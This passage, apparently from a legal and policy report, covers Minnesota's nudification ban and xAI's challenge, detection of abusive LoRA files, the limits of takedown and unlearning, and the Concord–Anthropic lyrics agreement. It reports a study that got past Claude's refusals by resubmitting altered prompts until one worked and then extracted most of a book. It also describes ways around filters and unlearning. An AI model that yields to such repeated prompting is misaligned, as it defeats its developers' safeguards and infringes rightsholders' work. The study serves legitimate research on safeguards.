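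**Companies that police misuse.** HF 1606 has no defence for a company that tried hard to prevent nudified images. As evidence of its enforcement, xAI says in its complaint that in 2026 it suspended 50,000 accounts and made 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and that there were 244 arrests. Minnesota treats the same figures as proof of how much illegal material the tool produces, and both readings can be correct.

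The missing defence matters because the penalty is so large. Suppose one in every 1,000 edit requests is for something the law forbids, and a filter catches 9,999 out of 10,000 of those. One request in ten million would then result in an illegal edit. At $500,000 each, the maximum penalties would average five cents per request, including the harmless ones, and that could easily exceed the profit per request. A court might impose much less than the maximum, but a cautious company might still switch the feature off.

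The exemption for technical skill might protect a company whose filter only skilled users could get past, since the company could argue that its service "requires" technical skill to nudify a picture. Legislators probably had artists in mind, and a court might not accept clever prompting as artistic or technological skill. But the argument would give companies a reason to build better filters, and it would not protect a service that complies with a plain request.

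**Creation and sharing.** xAI thinks the state should punish people who spread these images, as the law in *Casillas* does. Minnesota answers that the injury occurs when the tool makes the image, and that a rule against sharing works only if somebody sees the image and can identify who is responsible. The state cites testimony that over half of victims do not know who did it. Minnesota's argument is stronger here, because a law on sharing would not reach a man who keeps such images of 80 acquaintances on his own computer, and they would have no reason to suspect him.

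The law could include a defence for effective safeguards and an exception for verified consent without giving up that aim. The state could still act against nudify apps and against general editors with minimal safeguards. Whether the European ban applies already depends on both consent and safeguards.

### An injunction refused, then granted

The courts have not decided any of these questions. Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI emergency relief on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September, mainly because the company had waited almost three months after the governor signed the bill. He wrote that xAI would have acted sooner if it had "genuinely feared irreparable harm" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). He also found that the balance of harms favoured the state. His ruling did not discuss whether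 xAI was likely to win on First Amendment grounds (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, case timeline).

Masnick and Moody object that the judge relied on a case in which the challengers had waited six years to contest an electoral map. They argue that three months is an ordinary time to prepare a constitutional challenge. The state points out that the challengers of another Minnesota law with the same starting date went to court much faster. Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the US Justice Department took xAI's side.

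The state lost its advantage four weeks later. On 2 October, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, put the law on hold while xAI appeals, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was a single sentence without reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Courts normally consider a challenger's chances of success before granting an injunction, so the order is a mildly bad sign for Minnesota. It does not settle whether the law is constitutional, and the appeals court does not appear to have ruled on that since.

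The scope of the pause is also uncertain. News reports describe the whole law as on hold, but according to the U.S. District Court, District of Minnesota's *xAI TRO Order* (2026), xAI had asked the lower court to bar enforcement only "against xAI". If the appeals court granted no more than that, other companies may still have to comply.

HF 1606 was enforceable against xAI for about two months, too short a time to measure its effect on abuse, but it did affect the product. *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Grok had changed in the state before the September ruling, and MPR News (2026) reports that xAI had told the court it would suspend features for users there. xAI's complaint mentions colouring pages and restored family photographs among Grok's uses. HF 1606 does not cover these uses, as the state says, but people in Minnesota still lose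 them if a company responds to the penalties by withdrawing its whole image editor.

### Testing what a tool can do

Mai and colleagues explain why there is not yet a technical test that companies can rely on to check whether their tools are lawful, or that enforcers can rely on to prove that a tool is unlawful.

The simplest way to test a tool is to ask it for a forbidden image. In one study, researchers asked 155 face-swap services to put a face into a nude picture. About 70% (nearly 110) complied, and the rest had some kind of guardrail that made them refuse. A face swap can probably meet Minnesota's definition of nudification even though it doesn't remove anyone's clothes, because the result shows an intimate part that was not in the original picture of the person whose face was used.

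The result is much less useful under a test of intent, because a service built for pornography and one whose owner never thought about nudity may both comply with a request. Under the European test, the 30% that refused may matter more than the 70% that complied. If dozens of similar services can refuse, the rest will find it hard to argue that safeguards are technically impossible or unreasonably expensive. But a refusal in one study doesn't show that a service would resist a determined user.

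Police might seize a computer that has an image generator on it but no prompts or finished pictures. Showing that the generator can make abusive images would not prove what its owner wanted it for, since ordinary models can often make them too. Mai and colleagues suggest two measurements that might help. "Propensity" is how readily a model produces abusive images compared with other pictures. "Uplift" is how much easier abusive images are to produce with the tool than they were before.

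An investigator would learn more from measuring a model's propensity and uplift than from a simple yes or no. A model that adds nudity to requests for ordinary portraits looks more suspicious than one that needs twenty attempts to produce it. But a careless developer could also create a model with a high propensity by failing to clean the training data, so the measurement would be evidence of intent but not proof. Uplift is hard to measure because a proper experiment would ask volunteers to try to make criminal material with and without the tool.

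**Harmful ability can come from harmless parts.** "Inpainting" fills in a selected area of a picture, such as the space left by removing a stranger from the background. Someone could produce intimate images of a woman by combining an ordinary inpainting model with a small add-on file that reproduces her appearance, though neither part is an abuse generator by itself. Inpainting can also restore a model's ability to produce nudity after developers thought they had removed it, so a product can fail even if each part passed its own test.

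Minnesota's focus on the whole service works well for an app that combines the parts into a one-click tool, but less well when users assemble the parts themselves, because the technical-skill exemption may apply. A test of intent could still cover someone who made the add-on file for nudification, and researchers are developing ways to recognise specialised files without running them.

The choice of test pictures also matters. In one study of nudification on the forum 4chan, 55.8% of the targets were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. A filter that recognises famous faces would do well in a test that used pictures of celebrities but would not protect most of the people in that sample.

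Testing whether a tool will produce a nude image may itself be a crime, because a successful test creates the image. For adults, testers can avoid this problem by using pictures of volunteers who consent. Children cannot consent, and in England and Wales even a realistic image of a child who does not exist can be illegal. Researchers therefore often test with lawful substitutes, such as adult nudity, without knowing how well the results apply to child sexual abuse material.

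In England and Wales, section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates a "technology testing defence", which allows the government to authorise organisations to test whether an AI system can produce child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. The section has formally commenced, but Mai and colleagues report that the defence is not yet operational. The United States has no comparable exemption.

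Even once the defence is usable, it will protect only organisations the government approves. A journalist or independent researcher repeating the test on a new version of an app would also need approval, or would have to use only images of consenting adults. The restriction is understandable, because anyone caught with abuse images could otherwise claim to be a tester. But it leaves few people able to check a company's claim to have fixed the problem.

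A victim suing in Minnesota avoids some of this because she already has an image and does not need to make one. But she has to show which service produced it, and people who share such images rarely say how they made them. Some developers add hidden watermarks to their models' output, which could identify the source, but studies disagree about whether users can remove them by retraining the model.

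Reporting the fault to its owner does not always make sense either. Software researchers usually tell the company first and publish after it has had time to fix the fault. A nudify service profits from the fault, so a warning would mostly help it avoid detection. According to Mai and colleagues, researchers have no central body to report misuse of generative AI to instead.

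## Downloadable models and add-on files

Nudification apps and Grok run on computers that a company controls, so the company can change them after a complaint. But many image models are files that anyone can download and run at home, and somebody who objects to one can only ask a website to stop offering it. In that respect the model is an artifact, like a pirated film, and notice and takedown fits it fairly well because the file has an address and a host can delete it. Deleting a model also reduces a capability, since people who have not yet downloaded it can no longer get it from that website, although people who already have a copy can still use it.

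### Why control ends at the download

OpenAI launched its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 as an online service. The company blocked some requests, filtered the results, suspended suspicious users and kept adjusting its safeguards. Four months later, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion as a download. It came with a licence and a filter for sexual images, but the filter ran on users' computers, where they could switch it off. Some sexual content got past DALL-E 2's filters, but *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that people had used it to make intimate images of individuals on a large scale. Versions of Stable Diffusion became the main tools for making such images.

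A company that runs a model on its own servers sees what people ask for. Mai and colleagues explain that once people download a model, its developer has only indirect signs of use, such as download counts and the pictures people share. Some developers ask for contact details and agreement to a set of rules before a download. This records who obtained the model but does not limit what they do with it. A developer who learns of a fault can publish a corrected version, but anyone who wants the fault will keep the old version, which the developer cannot recall.

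Add-on files make the problem harder. A LoRA (short for "low-rank adaptation") is a small file that adapts an existing model to a particular person, style or subject. An image model consists largely of big grids of numbers, or matrices. A LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it is and adds a correction, which is the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 32,000 numbers, about 3% as many. The 16 is the LoRA's "rank". Sixteen was the most common rank among 63,288 LoRAs that Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) collected from a large hosting platform for *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*.

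The file is therefore small enough to send to a friend. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that making a LoRA of a real person can take as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. Most people who make LoRAs probably want an art style or a cartoon character, and hosts have good reason to welcome them. But a LoRA works with any copy of its base model, so people who have a copy can still use the LoRA after a host deletes the base model. If the host deletes only the LoRA, people can still use the base model to make another.

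### LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion 1.5

In March 2022 LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B, a list of links to billions of captioned pictures on the web. Developers used it to train image models, including the first versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel, a researcher at Stanford, reported that the dataset included links to CSAM. LAION released a cleaned version in August 2024, according to a chronology by Kamachee and colleagues.

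Removing a link from the list stops future developers from using the list to collect that picture. It does not delete the picture from the website that hosts it or from the computers of people who used the list in the previous two years, and it does not change models that are already trained.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was one of those models. Runway, one of the companies behind it, deleted its copy from the hosting site Hugging Face at the end of August 2024, but others who had copies put the model back online. Hawkins and colleagues found that it still had over 3 million downloads a month there when they wrote their 2025 study. Many of these may be repeat downloads by the same people or programs, but the withdrawal clearly did not make the model hard to find.

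It is also uncertain how much a cleaner dataset would have helped. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained small image models on separate pictures of blonde people and of people wearing glasses. The models could then produce pictures of blonde people wearing glasses, although the training data contained none. A model might similarly combine what it learned from ordinary pictures of children and from lawful adult pornography. For this reason, some developers also remove adult sexual content from the training data.

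Stability AI did this for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, a year before the Stanford findings. It released its next major model, SDXL, in July 2023 and did not explain in the technical report how it had treated sexual images. Kamachee and colleagues counted the variants of each generation on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. The last row of the table is derived from their figures.

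| | Stable Diffusion 1.x | Stable Diffusion 2.x | SDXL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult content removed before training | Mostly not | Yes | Not reported |
| Variants tagged as sexual | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Sexual variants per non-sexual variant | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Non-sexual variants | About 76,000 | About 930 | About 28,000 |

The number of sexual variants fell by a factor of 200 between the first two generations, and the number of non-sexual variants fell by a factor of about 80. People hardly adapted Stable Diffusion 2 for anything, so the drop in sexual variants is weaker evidence for filtering than its size suggests. The ratio in the third row is a fairer measure, and it fell by about 60%. That figure may understate the effect of filtering, since some users said they had abandoned the model because it could not produce nudity. Others complained that it was bad at depicting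 celebrities and imitating artists, which suggests that the filter was not the only change.

Filtering before release still has an advantage over deleting a model afterwards, because every copy has the same gap, including copies the developer will never see. A determined user can retrain the model to fill the gap, but that takes pictures, time and some skill. The drawback is that adults who want lawful nudity have to do the same work.

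### Add-on files of real people

Hawkins and colleagues collected the records of every model that uploaders to Civitai had labeled "Celebrity" and found that almost all of them were designed to produce realistic pictures of a particular person. They identified almost 35,000 model variants of this kind, mostly on Civitai, with about 15 million downloads since November 2022, or roughly 430 per file.

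The researchers looked more closely at 15,349 reasonably popular variants of Stable Diffusion and a newer model, Flux, from Civitai and Hugging Face. They read the names and descriptions, without running the models, and identified about 2,000 that depicted real people. Of these, 96% depicted women, and nothing suggested that the women had agreed.

A file that produces an actress's likeness is not necessarily a tool for making nude pictures of her. Civitai already prohibited explicit images of real people, so uploaders had reason not to advertise that use. The researchers could only look for hints, such as the tag "sexy", and they found many. The count also covers famous people better than private ones because it began with the "Celebrity" label, although some of the women had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

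Civitai also ran a system of "bounties", in which users who could not find the file they wanted could offer payment for particular AI-generated media. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer study the system in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026), and say that comparable platforms had nothing like it. Deleting a file does little if users can offer payment for a replacement on the same site.

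In May 2025, after new laws and pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned models designed to recreate the likeness of real people. A payment company has considerable power over a site because it can threaten all of the site's income without examining a single file, but this also makes it a crude regulator. The ban covers a harmless LoRA of a politician as well as one made for pornography, and uploaders who think it went too far cannot appeal to the payment company. Sites can also look for other ways to get paid. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, mention payments in cryptocurrency after mainstream processors had withdrawn.

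The news site 404 Media called the ban a "major blow" to the trade in non-consensual AI pornography. Users then archived more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, whose rules prohibited sexual content made without consent. According to the reporting that Kamachee and colleagues cite, some stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the ban reduced the number of abusive images. The 5,000 re-uploaded files are equal to about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted, so most may have become harder to find, though other archives exist. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched both sites for words that often appear in the names of abusive models and got more than 29,000 results. One of the words was "realistic", so the total is a reason to investigate but a poor estimate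 of the number of abusive models.

### Checking a file without making the abuse

A woman may find a file whose name and description suggest that it makes pornographic pictures of her. As with nudification apps, testing the file could create more of these pictures, and if the file depicts a child, testing it could be a crime. Kale and colleagues explain that in the United States, companies that develop or host models generally may not possess CSAM and may never generate it. Reporting hotlines may possess it and train detection software on it, but only law enforcement may generate it, and law enforcement often lacks the money or expertise to test models.

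The host can start with the metadata, meaning the file's name, description, sample pictures and any record of how its maker trained it. In the survey by Africa and colleagues, 21% of LoRAs came with a detailed training record, produced automatically by one popular program. Another 45% came from a program that recorded little more than the base model and a single trigger word. Uploaders also write the descriptions and can leave things out, so metadata can confirm a complaint, but a lack of evidence there does not refute it. A site that bans all models of real people has an easier task, because it only has to establish whom the file depicts, not what people do with it.

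**Reading the weights.** Africa and colleagues propose examining the LoRA's numbers without running it. For each correction BA, they calculate the direction in which it pushes the model's output most strongly (the leading left singular vector). They join these directions into one long list and train a simple classifier on it. They tested the method only on harmless files. On LoRAs trained on synthetic faces, the classifier separated children, youths and adults with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It did not confidently assign an age to any of 627 LoRAs of birds, textures and other unrelated subjects.

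These results are good, but they address a different problem. The host needs to know whether a file's maker combined children with sexual content. Recognising a child's face does not identify an abusive file, because a parent may lawfully train a LoRA on pictures of their child. The researchers say they cannot guarantee that the method would carry over to the host's problem.

**Measuring activity inside the model.** Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, came closer to the real problem. Image generators of this kind start from random noise and turn it into a picture in many small steps. The researchers attach the LoRA to its base model, feed in noise without any written request, and record the activity in chosen layers at each step. They stop before the model produces a picture. In the simplest version, they average the recordings:

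Φ = (1/mT) Σⱼ Σₜ Hₜ(νⱼ)

Here νⱼ is one of m noise samples, Hₜ is the activity at step t, and T is the number of steps. A classifier then learns to identify the kind of LoRA from the averages.

Authorised organisations provided access to real LoRAs specialised for CSAM: 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for Flux. The method identified all of them, but the samples are small enough that this result is also consistent with a true detection rate of about 85% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 96% for Flux. It wrongly flagged under 1% of ordinary LoRAs for the two older models and 4.2% for Flux, where security and computing limits allowed only four samples of noise per file. It also flagged a few percent of adult LoRAs, though some of those might contain abuse material.

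Even a 1% error rate matters a great deal when almost every file is innocent. Civitai reported that people trained 446,000 LoRAs on its site in 2024. If, purely for illustration, one in 1,000 were specialised for CSAM, a test that caught all 446 would also wrongly flag about 4,460 innocent files at that error rate.

| Innocent files flagged | False alarms per year | Share of flagged files that are abusive |
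| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | About 450 | 50% |
| 1% | About 4,500 | 9% |
| 4% | About 17,800 | 2% |

A large site could review 4,500 files a year, or about 12 a day, but the reviewers would have difficulty judging them. Unlike with a flagged picture, which they can simply look at, moderators are not allowed to generate the picture that would settle the matter for a flagged model. They could compare the metadata, run the second kind of test, hold the file back and refer the worst cases to the police. An uploader wrongly linked to child abuse by the software would need some way to object, and it is hard to see what evidence either side could produce.

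For now, these tests seem useful for deciding which files to examine first. A host that deleted every file they flagged would mostly delete non-abusive ones, unless abusive files are far more common than in this example.

**Identifying one person.** Both tests recognise a category of content, so the host can't use either to determine whether a file depicts the woman who complained. Mai and colleagues report that researchers have partly reconstructed training pictures of a person from a LoRA's weights. A host might therefore compare a file with a reference photograph without generating any images, but nobody has yet shown that this is reliable enough for handling complaints. Another method tests whether a particular picture was in the training data. It works better on small add-ons than on large models, but it still makes too many errors to serve as legal evidence, and the victim would have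 to know which picture to test.

**Recognising copies and descendants.** Once a host decides to remove a file, hash matching can find exact copies. Finding modified versions requires a fingerprint of how the model behaves, and Mai and colleagues describe fingerprinting techniques as immature. One early family of these techniques proved unreliable.

Tracing a model to its parent also raises a question of fairness. Nearly all the LoRAs in the survey by Africa and colleagues declared a base model, and for 69% it was a version of Flux. If a host removed Flux because of its worst descendants, most of the add-ons on that platform would lose their base model, even though nearly all of those add-ons are probably lawful.

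### Is hosting a model the same as hosting its images?

A host that knowingly leaves an illegal picture online can face serious liability, but its liability for hosting a file that can make such pictures is less clear. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour removal rule covers published intimate images, so a woman could use it to report sample pictures of herself on a model's page, but probably not the model itself.

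One argument for treating models and images alike relies on official guidance about file formats. The US Justice Department counts "data that can be converted into a visual image" as CSAM, and Ofcom's guidance in Britain is similar. The rule exists so that nobody can escape the law by storing pictures in a zip file. If a model's weights are also data that a computer can convert into images, existing laws on images might apply to the model.

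Mai and colleagues doubt that a model can be compared so simply to a zip file. Opening a zip file always returns the same pictures, whereas a model contains patterns learned from a huge number of pictures, and its output depends on the request. They think the technical question is whether somebody can recover a specific training image from the weights.

People can occasionally recover training pictures from a model. In one study, researchers took 350,000 of the most frequently duplicated pictures in a model's training data and recovered near copies of 109, or about one in 3,200. Models are more likely to memorise a picture that appears many times in their training data, so the rate for ordinary training pictures is presumably lower. Language models can memorise text in a similar way. A LoRA trained on 20 pictures could behave very differently from a model trained on billions, but there has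 been little research on recovering images from LoRAs.

On this evidence, the conversion argument is weak for general models. It would also apply too broadly. The training data for Stable Diffusion 1.5 came from a list that included links to CSAM, so if the model's weights counted as the images it was trained on, everyone who had downloaded it might possess illegal images. The argument is more plausible for an add-on whose maker trained it on a few abuse images, particularly if an investigator could recover one of those images from the add-on.

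Legislators can avoid the question of whether a model counts as a picture by writing rules about models directly. The criminal bans on generators do this, as does a civil law that Arkansas adopted in April 2025. It lets the state's attorney general sue the provider or developer of an image generator that someone used to make deepfakes, if the generator lacked reasonable safeguards. Courts must still decide what counts as reasonable for a file that the developer no longer controls. Removing sexual content from the training data is one of the few safeguards that every downloaded copy keeps.

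### Does removal matter once copies exist?

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sorts the technologies behind synthetic intimate images into 11 kinds, from training datasets to app stores and payment processors. It argues that when regulators and companies remove one image, model or app, another soon appears. After Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in February 2018, for instance, many of the members moved to a new site, MrDeepfakes.

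MrDeepfakes closed in early May 2025, a week after the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro examined what happened next on three other sites. To estimate what would have happened on each site without these events, they used a weighted average of its other pornographic sections that had closely tracked the deepfake section beforehand. On one site, the deepfake section received about 737 more posts a week than estimated. 4chan's "Adult Requests" board, where most threads asked for synthetic intimate images, received about 3,294 more.

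The study is good evidence that deepfake activity did not collapse, but weaker evidence that people moved from MrDeepfakes to these sites. Activity on the first site began rising in March, before either event, and 4chan had been offline for most of the two weeks before the vote. AI tools were also improving, which could have increased AI-generated content faster than other pornography regardless of what Congress did. Civitai's ban came in the same month, so the study cannot isolate its effect. The researchers saw no sign that the three sites were removing anything. The study tested the effects of a law's announcement and the loss of one large site, a year before the removal duty took effect.

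*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a later study of the same 4chan board, collected 41 days of posts from January to March 2026. These included 1,451 working links to models that the publishers described as sexual. Nearly all of these links pointed to a single archive, and 63% of the archived models had been deleted at least once from the site that originally hosted them. Deletion had failed for those models, but the study could only count models that were still available, so the 63% figure does not measure how many deleted models have disappeared for good.

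Among the 24,105 synthetic sexual images and videos identified on the board, 55.8% of targets were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. The comparison exaggerates the shift towards private people, because the earlier research covered different sites, including MrDeepfakes, which allowed only celebrities. The software that sorted the targets was also right only 88% of the time in a test on 100 images. If every mistake went in the same direction, the true share could be anywhere from about 44% to 68%. Even 44% would mean that a great many private people were targets. About three quarters of requests also concerned non-celebrities.

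The sexual models included 864 LoRAs of specific people, and 98.6% of those depicted famous women. Someone who wants a fake of a classmate usually does not need such a file, because newer tools can work from a single photograph. Civitai's ban on likenesses therefore probably protects famous women much better than it protects private people. Private people would benefit more if developers made general models worse at producing nudity.

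Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards are still useful once dangerous models are in circulation. They compare abusive models with pirated films, which determined people can always find, and cite research in which removing pirate links from search results increased legal sales by 11–14%. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike a film pirate, someone who wants an intimate picture of a colleague has no lawful version to buy and may keep looking. But many people who make these images are teenagers with few technical skills, and some of them would presumably give up.

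The 4chan data give this some support. People posted 16,876 requests in those 41 days, which suggests that many could not make the images themselves or did not want the trouble. Cui and colleagues could match only 23% of the requests to a reply, though their software probably missed some matches. Just 61 users who posted under a name supplied about a fifth of all the images and videos.

A deleted model can survive in an archive but reach fewer people than it did on the front page of a popular site. How many fewer is unknown, but a host could help to find out by publishing how often each file was downloaded before its removal and how often it was uploaded again. Screening files before publication should work better than deleting them later, because nobody has downloaded a copy yet. However, the whole burden of false alarms would fall on people who have just uploaded something and cannot easily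 prove what it does.

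## Requests to stop a model producing lyrics, characters or false claims about people

A hosting site can delete a LoRA because it is a separate file, but a language model does not store a song that way. What it has learned is spread across billions of shared weights, and nobody can identify the ones that hold a particular chorus. If a songwriter complains that a chatbot recites her lyrics, or a man complains that it falsely calls him a murderer, it is far from obvious what the company has to change to comply.

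### How a text ends up in the weights

A language model writes by repeatedly estimating which token (a word or part of a word) should come next. During training, software compares each estimate with the real next token and nudges the weights to make that token likelier. A text that appears many times in the training data produces many nudges in the same direction, until the model is almost certain of each token given the ones before it. Researchers call this memorisation. The chance that the model reproduces a passage of n tokens exactly is the product of the separate probabilities:

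P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If every token in a 200-token lyric has a probability of 90%, the chance of an exact copy is about one in 1.4 billion. That chance rises to 13% when each token's probability is 99%, and to 82% when it is 99.9%.

How much a model memorises varies greatly between texts. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter novel, but that even the largest models had not memorised most of the books tested.

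When a model makes a false claim about a person, often no document in its training data contains that claim. The model may have learned that a name tends to appear near words about a court case, without learning whether the person was the defendant, the witness or the reporter. Deleting a document from the training data won't reliably fix such an error.

### What each remedy removes

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two aims that complaints tend to conflate: removal, which eliminates the influence of particular training data on the weights, and suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely whatever the weights contain. The first two remedies in the table suppress outputs, retraining removes the data's influence, and unlearning is meant to remove it but usually only suppresses outputs.

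| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output filter | Which answers reach the user | The memorised text, and versions the filter does not recognise |
| Refusal training | How the model responds to ordinary requests | The memorised text, which unusual prompts may still bring out |
| Unlearning | The model's recall of chosen material | Traces that later changes to the model can revive |
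| Retraining without the material | The whole model | Anything the model can work out from its other data or from the prompt |
| Withdrawal | Access to the model | Copies that people already have |

A lyrics filter might block any answer that shares 20 consecutive words with a registered song. A model that changed every fifteenth word would always get past it. A threshold of five words would catch that version, but it would also block many ordinary sentences that appear in pop lyrics. A filter must also be able to recognise what it blocks. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer who removed Spiderman from an image model would still need a filter trained to recognise him, so the system as a whole would still contain information about him.

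In refusal training, developers show the model examples of requests it should decline and adjust its weights until it declines similar ones. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested these protections in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They resubmitted altered versions of a prompt to Claude 3.7 Sonnet until one got past its refusals, and in one case recovered about 96% of a book nearly word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced more than 70% of the first Harry Potter novel without altered prompts, while GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4%. Newer models have since replaced all four, but the experiment shows that refusal training can leave most of a book's text in a model.

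Unlearning tries to alter the weights without starting again. Training normally lowers a model's error, L, on a text. One common unlearning method raises the error on the text to forget while keeping it low on a sample of other material, by searching for weights θ that minimise

L_retain(θ) − λ L_forget(θ)

λ controls how strongly the method changes the model. If it is too low, the model can still reproduce the text, and if it is too high, the model gets worse at unrelated tasks. A developer can't predict exactly which other knowledge the method will damage.

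Recent results are discouraging for people who want material removed from a model. Zhang and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general usefulness. The treated models retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have forgotten, and 83% after their weights were compressed to four bits each, a routine step that lets a model run on cheaper hardware. Lee, Foote and colleagues had more success in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They trained a partly scrambled copy of the treated model on that model's outputs, and the copy resisted relearning the material about as well as a model retrained from scratch. This took 60–80% as much computing as full retraining, which is still an enormous amount for one complaint about one song.

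Researchers often call retraining from scratch the "gold standard". It guarantees that the deleted files had no influence on the new weights, but it does not guarantee what the model will produce. CommonCanvas, an image model, was trained on openly licensed pictures. The only ones showing Mickey Mouse were personal photographs, such as snapshots of Disney merchandise or costumes, yet the model could still draw him. To remove Spider-Man, a developer could also delete pictures of comic books, spiders and everything red and blue, but the model would then lose the ability to draw far more than that character.

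Some forms of exact removal are cheaper, such as dividing the training data among separate components and later retraining only the component that was trained on the disputed file. But the developer has to plan for this before training, so it can't help with an existing model, and Bogen and colleagues still consider such methods very expensive at the scale of generative AI.

Retraining does have one clear advantage over unlearning, which is that further training is less likely to restore what was removed. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data of fairly small language models. The models then withstood 10,000 steps of further training on such text, more than ten times as much as models protected by other methods. They could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt, and a model retrained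 without a lyric could presumably still use that lyric if a user pasted it in.

### The Concord agreement: reporting a failing safeguard

Universal, Concord and ABKCO, three music publishing groups, sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in October 2023 over the lyrics to 500 songs. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) alleges that when the publishers' investigators asked Claude for the lyrics to the 499 songs now in the case, it gave exact or nearly exact lyrics to all of them. Claude also reproduced lyrics in response to dozens of indirect requests, according to the motion. These outputs are evidence about the versions of Claude that the investigators tested, which people may no longer use.

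The two sides settled one part of the dispute early. Their agreement, Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), became a court order on 2 January 2025. It has four main terms:

1. Anthropic keeps its existing "guardrails" against infringing output, and applies consistent ones to text input and output in new models and products. It may change them if the change does not "materially diminish" how well they work.
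2. While the case lasts, the publishers may notify Anthropic in writing that the guardrails are failing to stop Claude from reproducing their lyrics or creating derivative works from them.
3. Anthropic must respond "expeditiously" and investigate, and the publishers must cooperate in good faith. Anthropic then has to explain in detail when and how it will fix the problem, or state clearly that it will not.
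4. The publishers can ask the court to step in quickly, and the court can enforce the agreement.

Publishers use a notice under this agreement to report a safeguard that isn't working, rather than a specific item as they would under section 512. The company has to look for the cause, and removing only the example in the complaint may not be enough. If it does nothing, it must give reasons, which provides the publishers with a written refusal they can show to a judge.

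The parties designed this process for two well-funded opponents already before a judge. An independent songwriter cannot use it. The word "expeditiously" is as vague here as in section 512, and nobody has to publish the notices or the answers. The parties also set no test for whether a change has weakened the guardrails, so if Anthropic replaced its filter, the publishers would have to show for themselves that the new one was worse.

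The term about derivative works could cause over-blocking. At a hearing on 21 October 2026, Judge Eumi Lee suggested that "mash-up" lyrics, which combine pieces of existing songs, might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. The publishers could still report a mash-up as a guardrail failure. If Anthropic then tightened its filter, it might block lyrics that users are entitled to make, and users have no part in the procedure.

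The publishers also asked the court to stop Anthropic from training future models on their lyrics. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025) reports that the judge refused this part of the preliminary injunction in March 2025. The order could have covered hundreds of thousands of works, including ones the publishers had yet to acquire, and Anthropic had no clear way to identify them. She also thought money could compensate for any harm, according to Music Business Worldwide. A company can't exclude songs from training unless somebody identifies them, though it can investigate a failing filter without a complete list.

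### When a safeguard becomes evidence against its owner

In October 2025 the judge let the publishers pursue claims that Anthropic was responsible for infringement by Claude's users. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers’ copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion* reports that Anthropic's guardrails counted against it at this stage, because they supported the argument that it could have known what users were doing. Anthropic had argued that general awareness of possible infringement is not enough for liability, and that automated measures against infringement do not give a company actual knowledge of it (Complete Music Update, 2025).

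Anthropic's objection has some force. If installing a filter helps to prove knowledge, a cautious lawyer might advise a smaller company not to install one. The publishers have also given different accounts of when Anthropic added guardrails, though they may be referring to different guardrails. Law360's *Music Publishers Can Pursue Copyright Suit Against Anthropic* reports that the judge gave weight to their assertion that Anthropic had guardrails against lyrics before the lawsuit. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports that they say in their 2026 motion that Anthropic added copyright guardrails only after they sued.

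In a note for a New York University law journal, Anderson proposes a test that would avoid this problem. A court would ask whether the developer had a reasonable alternative design or process that would have reduced infringement. It could consider whether the developer installed filters, had its own staff try to break them, closed repeat infringers' accounts, or even refused to let outsiders study the model. Installing a filter would then help the developer. Anderson concedes that courts would struggle to establish what was feasible at a given time in a secretive and fast-moving industry.

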